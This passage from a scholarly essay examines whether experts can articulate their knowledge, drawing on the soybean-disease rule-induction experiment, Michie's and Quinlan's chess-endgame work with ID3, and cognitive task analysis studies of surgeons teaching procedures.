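Accounts of the experiment give different results. The best-known is by Donald Michie, an Edinburgh computer scientist who championed learning from examples. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), he reported that the team used 307 training cases and 376 test cases of 19 diseases. Jacobsen's rules were right on 83% of the test cases, and the induced rules on more than 99%, with a single plant misclassified. Jacobsen then worked hard to improve his rules with the computer's help and raised their accuracy to 93%. After that he gave up and adopted the induced rules as his reference, and Michie reported that he was still using them.

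The 1983 report gives lower figures, from 340 test cases.

| | Stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The two accounts seem to describe different versions of the experiment. Michie took his numbers from a conference paper, *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* by Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976). Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham who later re-analysed the data, found that one of the 1980 papers left out four of the 19 diseases. This removed 17 training cases and 36 test cases, leaving 290 and 340. The 83% and the 71.8% therefore don't measure the same thing, and the 93% should not be read as an improvement on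 the 71.8%. The induced rules were more accurate in both versions, by about 16 percentage points in the first and 26 in the second.

Jacobsen removed more than half of his rules' errors once he could see where they failed, much as the MYCIN specialists did better with a particular case in front of them. So at least part of what his first rules lacked was knowledge he could state when prompted. The 93% may overstate how well the revised rules perform if he worked from the same cases that the team used to score them. Michie also had a stake in this account, since his laboratory had developed the method behind Expert-Ease, a commercial program for inducing rules. Still, Jacobsen's decision to give up his own rules for the program's is good evidence that he found the induced rules readable and useful.

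### Three leaf spots

In the 1983 test, the stated rules put the right disease somewhere on the list in 96.9% of cases, so most of the wrong first choices came from ranking another disease at least as high. *Combining Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Methods to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule-Bases* (Mahoney, 1996) prints the rules for 15 diseases. They suggest a reason for these errors, since three of the diseases, brown spot, alternaria leaf spot and frog-eye leaf spot, are similar.

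A plant might fall ill in August after normal rain, with unshredded leaves and large leaf spots that have no yellow halos or water-soaked margins. It would meet every significant condition for all three diseases. With the team's weights, each disease scores at least .8, and PLANT/ds lists all three. Their order depends only on the confirmatory conditions, which count for little. (Mahoney gives the weights as .9 and .1, which would bring the scores even closer together.) Edwards's tables show the same problem. When she ran a version of the stated rules on the test cases, brown spot was among the diagnoses for every plant with alternaria or frog-eye leaf spot.

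These three diseases make up 154 of the 340 test cases, so confusion among them could account for most of the gap between the stated and induced rules.

Mahoney's own experiment roughly measures how much was missing for each disease. His program started with the pathologist's rules and changed them until they fitted a set of training cases. After training on 100 cases, the rules for bacterial blight were almost unchanged, with no condition added or removed. The rules for brown spot grew from 6 conditions to 24 and had very little in common with the originals. The specialist's description had apparently been nearly sufficient for bacterial blight but quite inadequate for brown spot.

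The pathologist's stated rules were also more useful than the headline scores suggest. With fewer than 80 training cases, Mahoney's program was significantly more accurate than programs that learned without those rules. With more cases, a standard learning program matched its accuracy. Collecting 80 cases of a rare or new disease might take years.

Jacobsen may have been stating rules for a task he did not normally perform, so the leaf spots don't necessarily show that his skill was tacit. The team had limited the descriptors to what a grower could see, and a pathologist who can put a leaf under a microscope may seldom need to tell these diseases apart by eye.

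### Errors in the rules or errors in the data

Edwards tried to check the published scores in 1990 and 1991. She downloaded the soybean cases from the UCI Repository, a public collection of data for testing learning programs, and scored some of them by hand with the stated rules. She could not reproduce the published results, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot. Her notes survive in *Soybean data explanation*, a message that Bloedorn (1992) sent to the repository's keepers.

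The data contained contradictions. In 144 cases the stem was recorded as normal even though the plant had lodged (its stem had bent or fallen over). In another 39 the record gave a colour for the stem canker but also said there was no canker. Michalski's group sent Edwards a second file, but this was not the original either. It had 50 descriptors instead of 35 and exactly 17 cases of each disease. Comparing the files, she worked out that someone had probably reversed "yes" and "no" for lodging in the repository's version. Correcting this and the other contradictions made little difference. Averaged over the diseases, her version of the stated rules included the right disease in 82.9% of cases before the corrections and 83.0% after. This is well below the 96.9% in the 1983 report, but she used her own ranking of the conditions, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

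She also found two stated rules that looked wrong. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required less rain than normal, but all ten test cases in the repository had more than normal. In the second file, only one case in 17 had less. Both files contradict the rule, so either the pathologist made a mistake or someone reversed a sign when writing it down.

The other rule, for phyllosticta leaf spot, is harder to judge. The pathologist's version required normal or heavy rain, while the induced version required normal or light rain. The repository's test cases agreed with the induced rule, but all 17 cases in the second file agreed with the pathologist. Edwards could not determine which was right. If the repository's values are wrong and the original data had the same error, AQ11 learned the error from the training cases and scored higher on the test cases because of it, while the pathologist's correct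 rule scored lower. Any experiment that takes its training and test cases from one collection has this problem.

Neither rule can explain much of the overall result, since the two diseases account for only 20 of the 340 test cases. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, reported a more general fault in the program, which mishandled incomplete descriptions of plants. But this affected both sets of rules, so it casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on which set was better.

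### What AQ11 took from the experts

The soybean system's rules were learned from examples, but its descriptors came from people who knew the subject. AQ11 could select and combine the 35 or so descriptors it was given, but it could not propose a new observation, such as checking the underside of a leaf. Michie presented the system as built exclusively from examples, yet he knew of no source other than the specialist for deciding what to measure. He thought that specialists did this without difficulty, although they often included measurements that turned out to be unnecessary.

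Ben-David and Mandel (1995) objected in *Classification Accuracy* that AQ11 had used prior knowledge from experts, so the experiment had compared a mixture of learning and elicitation with elicitation alone. The objection does not remove the induced rules' advantage, because the stated rules also benefited from expert descriptors. But it does show that the learning program replaced only part of the experts' work. Before AQ11 began, people had already settled the relevant concepts, the stage that Buchanan and Shortliffe found hardest. The pathologists also supplied the diagnoses.

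The descriptors limited how accurate either set of rules could be. Mahoney found two plants in the data with identical descriptions, one diagnosed with frog-eye leaf spot and the other with alternaria leaf spot. No rule written in these descriptors could get both cases right. Different experts had made the two diagnoses, and they may have disagreed, or one of them may have seen something that no descriptor recorded.

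The two diagnoses also show that the decisions in the test cases did not all come from one person. The experiment therefore measured how well Jacobsen's rules agreed with pathologists' diagnoses rather than with his own.

### Students who graded lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel measured fidelity directly. They asked business students in Jerusalem to grade 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale. Each lecturer had ratings from 0 to 4 for teaching of important concepts, teaching method, ability to interest students, and attitude towards students. The students then wrote rules to explain their own grades, preferably in if-then form. The researchers told them this was usually difficult and encouraged them to make the rules match their grades as closely as they could. Most finished the grading in under twenty minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules.

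The researchers trained several learning programs on 70% of each student's grades and kept the remaining 30% for testing. They scored each method by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades. Neural networks had an error of 0.319. Linear regression, which gives each quality a fixed weight and adds them up, had 0.533, and a learning program designed for ordered grades had 0.551. The students' own rules had an error of 1.269 and did worse than the neural network for all fourteen students.

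An error of 1.269 is very large for this scale. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so always guessing the average grade would have given an error of about 0.98. On average, the students' explanations predicted their grades less accurately than that guess would have.

Some of this may be due to the form of the rules. Four qualities with five levels each give 625 possible combinations, and the students wrote about thirteen rules each. The success of regression suggests that many students were roughly adding up the four ratings, which is easy to do but hard to express in a few if-then rules. A student who knew that all four qualities counted could still have written a poor set of rules.

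Ben-David and Mandel warned against concluding from their result that learning programs always do better. The problem was simple and may not have required any expertise, the students were not experienced decision-makers, and grading imaginary lecturers may have given them little reason to write accurate rules. The researchers also treated the first version of the rules as final, whereas engineers normally revise an expert system over a long period. The sample was small and selective, since only 14 of the 39 students who graded lecturers completed the rules to their own satisfaction. If the others stopped because they could not explain their grades, the results for the whole group would have been worse.

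Mahoney gives a second-hand example in which the professionals had plenty of time. The US tax authority asked a team of five to write down the rules for choosing which returns to audit. Individually, they had little trouble classifying returns, and they seldom disagreed. Writing the rules took them slightly more than two years, and the rules classified just over 90% of returns correctly.

The soybean rules were mostly incomplete rather than inaccurate. Jacobsen named symptoms that usually put the right disease on the list, but too few to distinguish it from similar diseases, and he added some of the missing information after seeing the errors. Only the rain condition for rhizoctonia root rot looks plainly inaccurate, and that could be a copying mistake. The students' rules had low fidelity, but their errors could come from missing rules, a poor format or a mistaken idea of how they graded,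 and the experiment cannot distinguish these causes. This evidence falls far short of showing that experts generally describe one method and use another.

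## Chess endgames: learned rules that experts could not read

Michalski's team scored both sets of soybean rules against pathologists' diagnoses, which could be wrong. Chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain on the board, don't have this problem because a computer can work out the right answer for every position. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh and its collaborators used endgames to study what experts can put into words and what a program can learn without their help. Some of the rules their programs learned were accurate and fast, but chess masters could not understand them.

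### A table with every answer

To build a table of answers, a computer starts with the positions in which the attacker has already won, for instance by checkmate. It marks every position from which the attacker can move directly to one of these, then every position in which all of the defender's moves lead to a marked one. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark. The attacker cannot force a win from any position left unmarked.

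Endgames had other advantages. Shapiro (1983), in the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, points out that chess has exact rules, a large literature and a numerical scale of skill. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty by removing pieces. King and pawn against king has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move, and masters find it almost trivial. King and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion and White to move, has 209,718 positions, and players of international standard find it difficult.

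A program that learns from such a table learns about the endgame, not about any player, so rules that look strange to a master do not show that the master's own knowledge cannot be put into words.

### Know-how and say-how

Michie used "know-how" for what an expert can do and "say-how" for what the expert can articulate. Feigenbaum's bottleneck lies between the two. Michie argued that engineers could tolerate the bottleneck if it were equally narrow for every task, because with patience they could eventually extract the expertise. But if experts can articulate only a smaller share of more complex skills, patience will not help with the hardest tasks, where expert systems would be most valuable.

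He believed that experts' articulacy does fall in this way, and wrote that his laboratory's "quite extensive tests" had given conclusive results. But he gave no figures and did not say which skills the tests covered or how the laboratory measured the share of a skill that an expert had stated. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army, repeat the claim more cautiously, saying that it "seems" to be so. The claim differs from Waterman's paradox, which compares people of different skill rather than tasks of different complexity.

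Shapiro's two endgames offer some support. Chess manuals contained only scrappy, vague rules for the easier one. He knew of no written rules for the harder one, and the masters he consulted thought nobody could ever write a complete set. But two endgames are a very small sample, and the writers of manuals may have seen little demand for such rules. A proper test would ask players to write rules for several endgames of increasing difficulty, then use the table to score both the rules and the players' own judgements. The gap between the two scores should widen as the endgames get harder.

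Shapiro also pointed to how long writing the rules would take. Engineers considered one finished rule per day of work adequate progress, and one estimate put the number of chess patterns a grandmaster knows at about 50,000. At that rate, writing them all down would take about 200 working years. Shapiro noted, however, that a pattern is not always equivalent to a rule. The rate also depends heavily on the method. At the pace pathologists later reached with ripple-down rules, 50,000 rules would take about 1,070 hours.

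Michie proposed instead that the machine learn from examples, as AQ11 had. He observed that experts training an apprentice seldom recite the rules of their craft and mostly present a carefully ordered series of cases. If a program could learn the same way, the expert would only have to read its rules and say whether they made sense.

### How ID3 builds a decision tree

The program that made this practical began as a class exercise. In 1978 Michie, then teaching at Stanford, set his students an endgame problem he thought too complex to program by conventional means. Ross Quinlan, a visitor from Sydney, tried it with a method the psychologist Earl Hunt had published in the 1960s. Quinlan's extended version, ID3, became the basis of most commercial programs for learning rules. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* describes the method as suitable for any task of sorting objects into classes,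 such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms.

ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a verdict. It chooses each question by how much the answer reduces the uncertainty about the verdict. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a share *p* of the positions are lost and a share *q* are safe, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*

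This is 0 when all the positions have the same verdict and 1 when they are evenly divided.

Suppose White has a king and rook, Black has a king and knight, and the program must learn when the knight is lost. The eight positions below are invented.

| Position | Rook attacks king, with knight behind it | Knight next to its own king | Knight on edge of board | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | lost |
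| 2 | yes | no | yes | lost |
| 3 | yes | no | no | lost |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | safe |
| 5 | no | no | yes | safe |
| 6 | no | yes | no | safe |
| 7 | no | yes | no | safe |
| 8 | no | no | no | safe |

Three of the eight positions are lost, so the starting entropy is 0.95. ID3 then tests a split on each column. The first column divides the positions into two groups of four. The "no" group contains only safe positions, so its entropy is 0. The "yes" group has three lost positions and one safe one, so its entropy is 0.81. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.41. The second column averages 0.61 and the third 0.91, so ID3 splits first on the column with the lowest average, the rook's attack.

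It then repeats the process within the "yes" group, where the second column separates the three lost positions from the safe one. The finished tree classifies the knight as lost if the rook attacks the king with the knight behind it (a skewer), unless the knight is next to its own king. This makes sense in chess because the king has to step out of the attack, which exposes the knight, but a king that stays beside the knight can recapture. The tree contains no test for the edge of the board.

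When the table is large, ID3 builds a tree from a small sample of positions, tests it on others, and adds some of those it gets wrong to the sample. It then discards the tree and builds a new one from the enlarged sample. On a hard problem, it may do this about 20 times.

### Accurate, fast and unreadable

Michie's original exercise was to recognise positions in which the side with the knight is to move and, whatever it does, will lose the knight or be checkmated on the next move. A master sees this almost at a glance. Quinlan then tried a harder version, in which the side with the rook moves first and must find the move that forces this outcome. Masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

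Quinlan worked out 49 attributes, and ID3 used them to build a tree from 715 positions. The tree had 177 nodes (questions and verdicts) and took 34 seconds to build on a Cyber 172, a large computer of the time. Quinlan also spent months writing the best program he could by hand, acting as both expert and engineer. The learned tree was equally accurate and ran five times faster. As Michie acknowledged, the 34 seconds do not include the human work of finding the attributes. Comparing them with Quinlan's months therefore overstates how much labour ID3 saved, but the tree's advantage in running speed is unaffected.

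However, when the researchers showed the tree to a chess master, he or she could not understand any of it. Michie described the result as "just a total blackout". His group found the same with other chess problems, and industrial partners had the same problem in circuit-board testing and process control. Quinlan agreed with Michie that a structure people cannot understand and use does not count as knowledge. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a tree a player could follow, but the people who reported the failure were promoting the method and had little reason to exaggerate it.

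ID3's trees can be hard to read because the program picks the question that best divides the remaining positions, even if no player would think of asking it at that point. A tree may also have to repeat the same series of questions in several branches. Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* shows how much difference the format can make, using one of Quinlan's simpler problems from the same endgame. ID3's tree for the problem's 647 cases has 20 endpoints. The version produced by Gaines's program, Induct, fits in a sentence and is stored as a general rule with exceptions, much as in ripple-down rules.

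The knight is safe unless three conditions hold: the rook bears on both the black king and the knight along one line, the knight is far from its own king or next to the white king, and the rook is out of the black king's reach or next to the white king. Roughly, this means that Black can neither save the knight nor take the rook. The rule covers 613 cases by default and 34 by exception. ID3's tree gives the same answers, but a player would have to piece this idea together from branches scattered across the tree.

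An unreadable program can also do practical harm. Shapiro retells the case of the Hoogovens steel mill, where output fell sharply in 1975 after the company installed a highly automated control system, and the mill became less productive than plants with traditional controls. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand how the programs made decisions. They tended to stand back until something was clearly going wrong, and by then it was too late to prevent losses. The question of whether people can learn from a machine's chess came up again with AlphaZero, a neural network that taught itself the game.

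### Dividing the problem first

Shapiro's remedy was structured induction. Chess experts first divided the problem into sub-problems they could name, and divided these further where necessary. ID3 then learned a separate small tree for each. Every sub-problem had to be solvable with at most seven attributes, and the code to calculate each attribute from the board had to fit on one screen.

In the harder endgame, White has a pawn about to become a queen and Black has a rook. White can force a win in 129,825 of the 209,718 positions. Shapiro's solution has nine trees with 122 nodes in all. The top tree asks, in effect, these questions:

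- Can White safely capture the rook? If so, White wins.
- If not, can Black delay the pawn's promotion, or does Black control the promotion square?
- Is White in stalemate, or does Black have a good threat of a delayed skewer?

If the answer to all the later questions is no, White wins. A player can follow this without knowing how the program identifies a "good" skewer threat, because a separate tree defines that. The complete set of trees gave the right answer for every position.

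So a complete written procedure was possible for an endgame that masters had thought nobody could codify. This does not show that the masters already knew the procedure, even tacitly.

The method required a lot of human work. Experts had to divide the problem, identify the important features and supply examples, many of which came from the former Scottish champion Danny Kopec. A programmer had to code 36 features. Shapiro found that experts were poor at supplying a full set of examples in advance, and did best when they dealt with one aspect at a time and could see the program's mistakes. He therefore wrote an interactive version of ID3 that let them add examples as the tree developed. The registrar built PEIRS in a similar way.

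Dividing the problem into sub-problems was probably among the most laborious parts of the work. Stephen Muggleton, also in Michie's group, wrote a program called Duce that proposed sub-problems for a person to accept or reject. According to Gaines, Duce reached a correct solution with 13 sub-problems in a short time compared with Shapiro's work.

Gaines also gave Induct all 3,196 distinct combinations of attribute values, without dividing them into sub-problems. The result was about as simple as Shapiro's structure and had much the same top level, though it handled 53 rare cases differently. This suggests that a better format can replace some of the experts' work, but Induct still used features that Shapiro and the experts had defined while dividing up the problem. Gaines judged the result comprehensible but did not test it on chess players. He considered Shapiro's separate trees fairly hard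 to understand, and incomprehensible once combined, whereas Shapiro had presented them as readable.

Michie reported that the approach also worked outside chess. EARL, a program built from a hierarchy of small learned rules, diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers from the gases dissolved in their cooling fluid. In 30 test cases, its diagnosis always matched that of the expert it was based on. With so few cases, however, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 90%.

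### Learning from a perfect table

Michie's group also tested whether a person could learn an endgame from its table. They chose king and two bishops against king and knight, which specialists had assumed was generally a draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories published a table showing that the bishops nearly always win. John Roycroft, who edited a magazine on endgames, agreed to study it. He was a leading authority on endgames, though not a master in ordinary play, and had earlier played king and rook against king and knight without error in a test against a table.

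From October 1984, Roycroft studied the new endgame with any help he liked except the table, from which he saw only 12 sample lines of play. The researchers tested him, then gave him unlimited access to the table and planned to test him again. For any position, the table listed all the best moves and the number of moves left to the win, but did not explain why those moves were best. Michie and Hayes-Michie conclude that Roycroft could not master the whole endgame but achieved "at least partial mastery".

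Before his intensive study began, Roycroft wrote a description of one of the longest wins, based on an article he published in 1983. He divided the win into five phases. In the first, White frees a trapped piece, which may take a dozen moves. In the second, Black retreats to a defensive formation near a corner, which two chess writers had described in 1851. In the third, White drives Black out by reaching one of only four positions. Another player could aim for these goals. The fourth phase is the longest, at more than 20 moves, and the one Roycroft could explain least. He wrote of "excruciating slowness and mystery" without giving a method. In the fifth, Black loses the knight.

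The group then chose an endgame they expected to be even harder, queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and endgame specialists a 71-move win from a table and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others were "apparently awed by the complexity", but they may just have been too busy to answer an unpaid request.

According to all three replies, White has to force the black pieces to the edge of the board and keep them out of a formation that would draw. The replies differed on how the win proceeds. According to one, it had no special phases. Another put the breaks between phases after moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third put them after moves 10 and 43. The writer of the longest reply could name many short manoeuvres but saw no pattern that would help a player find them in the right order. This writer suspected that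 there was none, and asked of the phases that people invent, "are they really there?"

That suspicion matters for Michie's claim. These masters were explaining a computer's moves rather than a skill of their own. If the best play in an endgame has no short description, no amount of self-knowledge would let an expert give one. Michie's group called such problems ultra-complex, and the difficulty of explaining them may come more from the task than from the person.

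### Choosing what the program sees

In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield doubted Michie's view that experts can easily name the features a program should use. Experts also have to decide what values the features can take and pick suitable examples. Bloomfield questioned why experts who do not know how they reach their decisions should be any better at making these choices.

He tested Expert-Ease, the commercial version of ID3, on ten points on a graph. Each had an X value, a Y value and a label showing whether it lay on the line where X equals Y. A person would soon see the rule, but Expert-Ease could test X and Y only separately, so it divided the graph into rectangles marked "yes" and "no". More examples would give smaller rectangles but never the line. The program would have found the rule immediately if someone had added a third attribute, whether X equals Y, but that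 person would already have stated the rule by adding it.

Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in the chess work. An attribute such as a check that uncovers an attack by another piece contains a good deal of chess knowledge before learning begins. But Bloomfield's example is extreme because a single attribute contains the whole answer. Shapiro's experts supplied 36 features, and ID3 still had to find which combinations decided the game.

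The choice of examples causes more trouble outside chess. Chess rules can be checked against a table of every position, but a doctor cannot list every possible patient. Bloomfield borrowed a case in which every patient used as an example has a different age, so a program could separate the diagnoses perfectly by age even though age had nothing to do with the disease. An expert would notice this mistake but might accept a more plausible one. Bloomfield also warned that an expert's approval of a learned rule does not show that the expert uses it. He thought induction best suited to subjects with clearly defined attributes and enough examples to cover the cases likely to arise, and he accepted that it had worked for chess endgames.

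Michie's group hoped programs would invent the attributes too. Muggleton's next program, Cigol, began with an easy problem, learning which positions of two kings and a rook are illegal. The user entered two positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. Cigol first proposed a rule that was too general, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation that held between ranks 4 and 5 and between ranks 5 and 6, and the user, prompted for a name, typed "adjacent".

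## Surgeons: how many steps experts leave out when they teach

Michie's group could check a player's rules for an endgame against a table of correct answers. Surgery has no such table, so researchers must compile a full description of an operation before they can measure how much surgeons leave out when they teach it. They do this with cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of structured methods for finding the steps and decisions in skilled work. The main studies come from the University of Southern California, where the educational psychologist Richard Clark worked with surgeons who trained residents, the physicians learning a specialty. The surgeons in these studies typically described no more than half of the steps and well under half of the decisions. But the samples are tiny, and a surgeon who leaves out a step may still be able to describe it.

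### From six interviews to one procedure

Yates and Feldon (2011), in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, report that more than 100 methods are called CTA. Clark's group used one based on separate interviews with several experts. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, applied this method to the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck.

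The researchers began by interviewing six trauma surgeons individually. Each surgeon explained the goal of the operation, the equipment, when to operate and when not to, the main steps, and the standards for doing it well. For each decision, the surgeon also had to give the alternatives and the conditions for choosing each one.

The researchers then wrote up each interview as a procedure made of actions and decisions. Anyone in the room can see an action, such as cutting across the membrane below the Adam's apple, but an observer could easily miss a decision, such as judging that the patient needs the operation.

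Each surgeon corrected their own write-up. The researchers merged the six corrected versions into a single reference procedure, which they called the gold standard, and sent it back to all six surgeons to correct again. Some analysts also ask someone outside the original group to check the merged version. Jury (2015), in *Using Individual Cognitive Task Analysis to Capture Expert Writing Instruction*, merged interviews with three English teachers and had a fourth teacher check the result.

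To score a lesson, researchers mark which steps of the reference procedure the expert mentioned in the transcript. The omission rate is the share of reference steps that are missing. Some studies also separate saying what to do from saying how to do it. For example, a surgeon who tells a trainee to open the membrane has said what to do, but not how to do it by cutting across the membrane and spreading the opening to between 5 and 10 millimetres.

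The omission rate measures only how complete a surgeon's explanation is. It does not change if the surgeon adds a useless step or gives a false reason for a real one, so it does not measure how accurate the explanation is.

### Three surgeons teach a colonoscopy

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. Each taught a resident who had little experience of the procedure and was only watching. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. They then interviewed the same surgeons and produced two lists, one of 26 essential steps and one of decisions.

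| | Steps for which the surgeon said what to do | Steps for which the surgeon said how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The percentages fit 16 better, so the surgeons probably described seven, four and six decisions.

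Some of the gaps have ordinary explanations. The list of steps begins with getting the patient's consent and checking the equipment, which a surgeon may do before the lesson starts. It also includes removing polyps, and one of the decisions is whether to use a hot or a cold wire loop. A surgeon whose patient had no polyps had little reason to mention either. Other decisions concern trouble getting the camera past a particular bend, which may not have happened that day. Sullivan and colleagues filmed each surgeon only once and acknowledged that a harder case might have led the surgeons to recall more.

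The surgeons might also have left out details on purpose because they were teaching a beginner. To guard against this, the researchers asked them after the procedure to describe it again in full and add anything they had missed. But the published scores come only from the films, so they do not show how much the surgeons added.

Sullivan and colleagues concluded that practice had made the skill automatic and that the surgeons had "literally lost access" to parts of it. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the missing steps and decisions came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them could describe each item when asked the right question. The researchers also warned that they had found no accepted list of steps to compare theirs with, and that only one analyst had worked on it. A second analyst might have divided the procedure differently.

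### What prompting recovers

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a later experiment that goes further towards distinguishing what surgeons leave out from what they cannot put into words. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy and then interviewed them about it. Three more surgeons gave cognitive task analysis interviews. The resulting reference list had 46 steps, made up of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

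While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to do only 13% of the actions. Overall, they left out about 28 of the 46 steps.

The experts first described the operation without help and gave an average of 20 of the 46 steps. The interviewer then prompted them with structured questions, and the average rose to 31.

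The unprompted descriptions were only slightly fuller than the lessons, which had covered about 18 steps. If the experts had left steps out of their lessons mainly to avoid overloading a beginner, they would probably have told the interviewer much more. It seems they either believed their descriptions were complete or did not realise how much detail the interviewer wanted.

Prompting recovered 11 of the 26 steps missing from the average unprompted description. The experts could state these steps but had not thought to. These omissions fit the milder claim about the bottleneck, that experts leave things out and need reminding. Jacobsen had improved his soybean rules in much the same way once he could see where they failed. Prompting may inflate the count, because an expert asked about a decision may describe one they do not normally make.

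The experts still left out the other 15 steps after prompting, but they may have been able to state them. The reference list also drew on other surgeons, who may operate differently or mention things that the three experts consider too obvious to count as steps. A better question might have brought out some of the missing steps.

When researchers compile a reference list from interviews, a step gets onto it only if some expert has put it into words, so the list leaves out anything that every surgeon does but none can describe. The omission rate therefore misses knowledge that is tacit for everyone, and it overstates how many of the listed steps a surgeon is unable to state.

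The percentages also depend on how finely the analysts divide the work. The list contained only five decisions, so remembering one more would have raised an expert's score by 20 percentage points. Campbell and colleagues' checklist for the same operation has 17 numbered steps. It was made for marking trainees and did not need to be as detailed, but the same lesson could score quite differently on the two lists.

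### A shunt, and one surgeon's interview

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Ten trauma surgeons described the procedure separately. Four did so from memory, five had surgical instruments and visual aids to simulate it with, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview.

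The surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Heavy use of the simulation made surgeons' descriptions of the steps more complete. Cognitive task analysis (CTA) produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the others.

The last result comes from a single surgeon, who might have given an unusually good description under any method. An eleventh surgeon approved the final CTA procedure. If the researchers then used that procedure to score the other descriptions, the surgeon who supplied it was bound to do well. The benefit from the simulation is easier to accept because several surgeons contributed to that result, and because it agrees with what MYCIN's developers and Shapiro found, that experts say more when they have something specific in front of them.

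### Where the 70% comes from

The best-known claim in this literature is that experts leave out 70% of what they know, but people who cite the number mean different things by it.

In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a course for researchers, Yates, Feldon and Clark state that experts describing a complex task omit about 70% of the decisions they make. Jury broadens this to "up to 70%" of the critical information a novice needs, and attributes the figure to a 2006 paper by Feldon and Clark. Jury also cites a 2004 study by David Feldon for the finding that 70% of experts were unaware of the strategies they used. That figure is a proportion of experts, not of the steps they leave out.

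Popular versions make stronger claims. In an interview in The Independent Educator's *Two key questions for education today* (2013), Clark said that people are aware of about 30% and that the rest, mostly decisions, is "not available to you". In *The science of smart four secrets to lift the curse of expertise*, the science writer Annie Murphy Paul quotes Ken Koedinger, who builds tutoring programs at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that experts can articulate only about 30% of what they know.

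The surgical studies support the 70% figure for decisions. Surgeons left out 57% to 75% of them in the colonoscopy study, nearly 70% in the shunt study when they worked from memory, and 73% in the cricothyrotomy study. The figure does not hold for every kind of step, since the cricothyrotomy experts mentioned about half of the actions. Clark's phrase "not available" is too strong, because surgeons recalled a good share of the missing steps when prompted within one interview. Measuring what share of all their knowledge experts leave out would require a complete list of that knowledge.

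### How much each further expert adds

If one expert's account is incomplete, an engineer can ask others. In a study that Clark's group often cites, Chao and Salvendy (1994) measured how much this helps. They recorded six expert programmers working on difficult software faults, then asked them to explain what they had done. One programmer's account covered 41% of the steps in diagnosing a fault, 53% in removing it and 29% in interpreting the program's behaviour. When the researchers pooled all six accounts, coverage rose to 87%, 88% and 62%.

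The 29% for interpretation may be one source of the idea that experts can state only 30% of what they know, but a single programmer did considerably better on the other two tasks.

Each additional programmer added an average of seven to nine percentage points. The early ones presumably added more than the later ones, whose accounts would have repeated more of what others had said. Consulting several experts can therefore help an engineer ease the bottleneck, since others will mention much of what one expert leaves out.

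The study also partly avoids the weakness of the surgical reference lists, because Chao and Salvendy compared the accounts with a record of the programmers at work. More than a third of the interpretation steps did not appear in any of the six accounts. These steps are better candidates for tacit knowledge than anything a surgeon left out of a lesson, but a researcher has to infer most of them from what a programmer types and may infer some that never took place.

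Researchers have not agreed on how many experts are enough. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because work in other fields suggested two to five, and noted that nobody knew the right number for surgery. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two societies of endoscopic surgeons, recommends interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months. The framework has a different purpose, because a test of surgeons' quality has to be fair to people who operate in different ways. Still, a reference list from three surgeons at one hospital probably omits some good practice and includes some local habits.

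### Which methods get the most out of an expert

Sullivan and colleagues estimated that cognitive task analysis (CTA) takes 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise captured, and they spent about 30 hours analyzing colonoscopy. It would therefore help an engineer to know which method captures the most expertise per hour, but few researchers have compared methods directly.

In the late 1980s, Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues ran some of the best-known comparisons of methods for drawing out what experts know. They tested people who knew a subject such as the classification of rocks. The methods included interviews, thinking aloud while solving problems, and sorting cards that named the items into groups and explaining the groups. Another was laddering, in which the person built a hierarchy of concepts by answering questions about what lay above and below each one. Thinking aloud took more time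 and yielded less than the artificial tasks of sorting and laddering, which fits a subject that consists largely of categories. Thinking aloud might do better on an operation, where the order of the steps matters.

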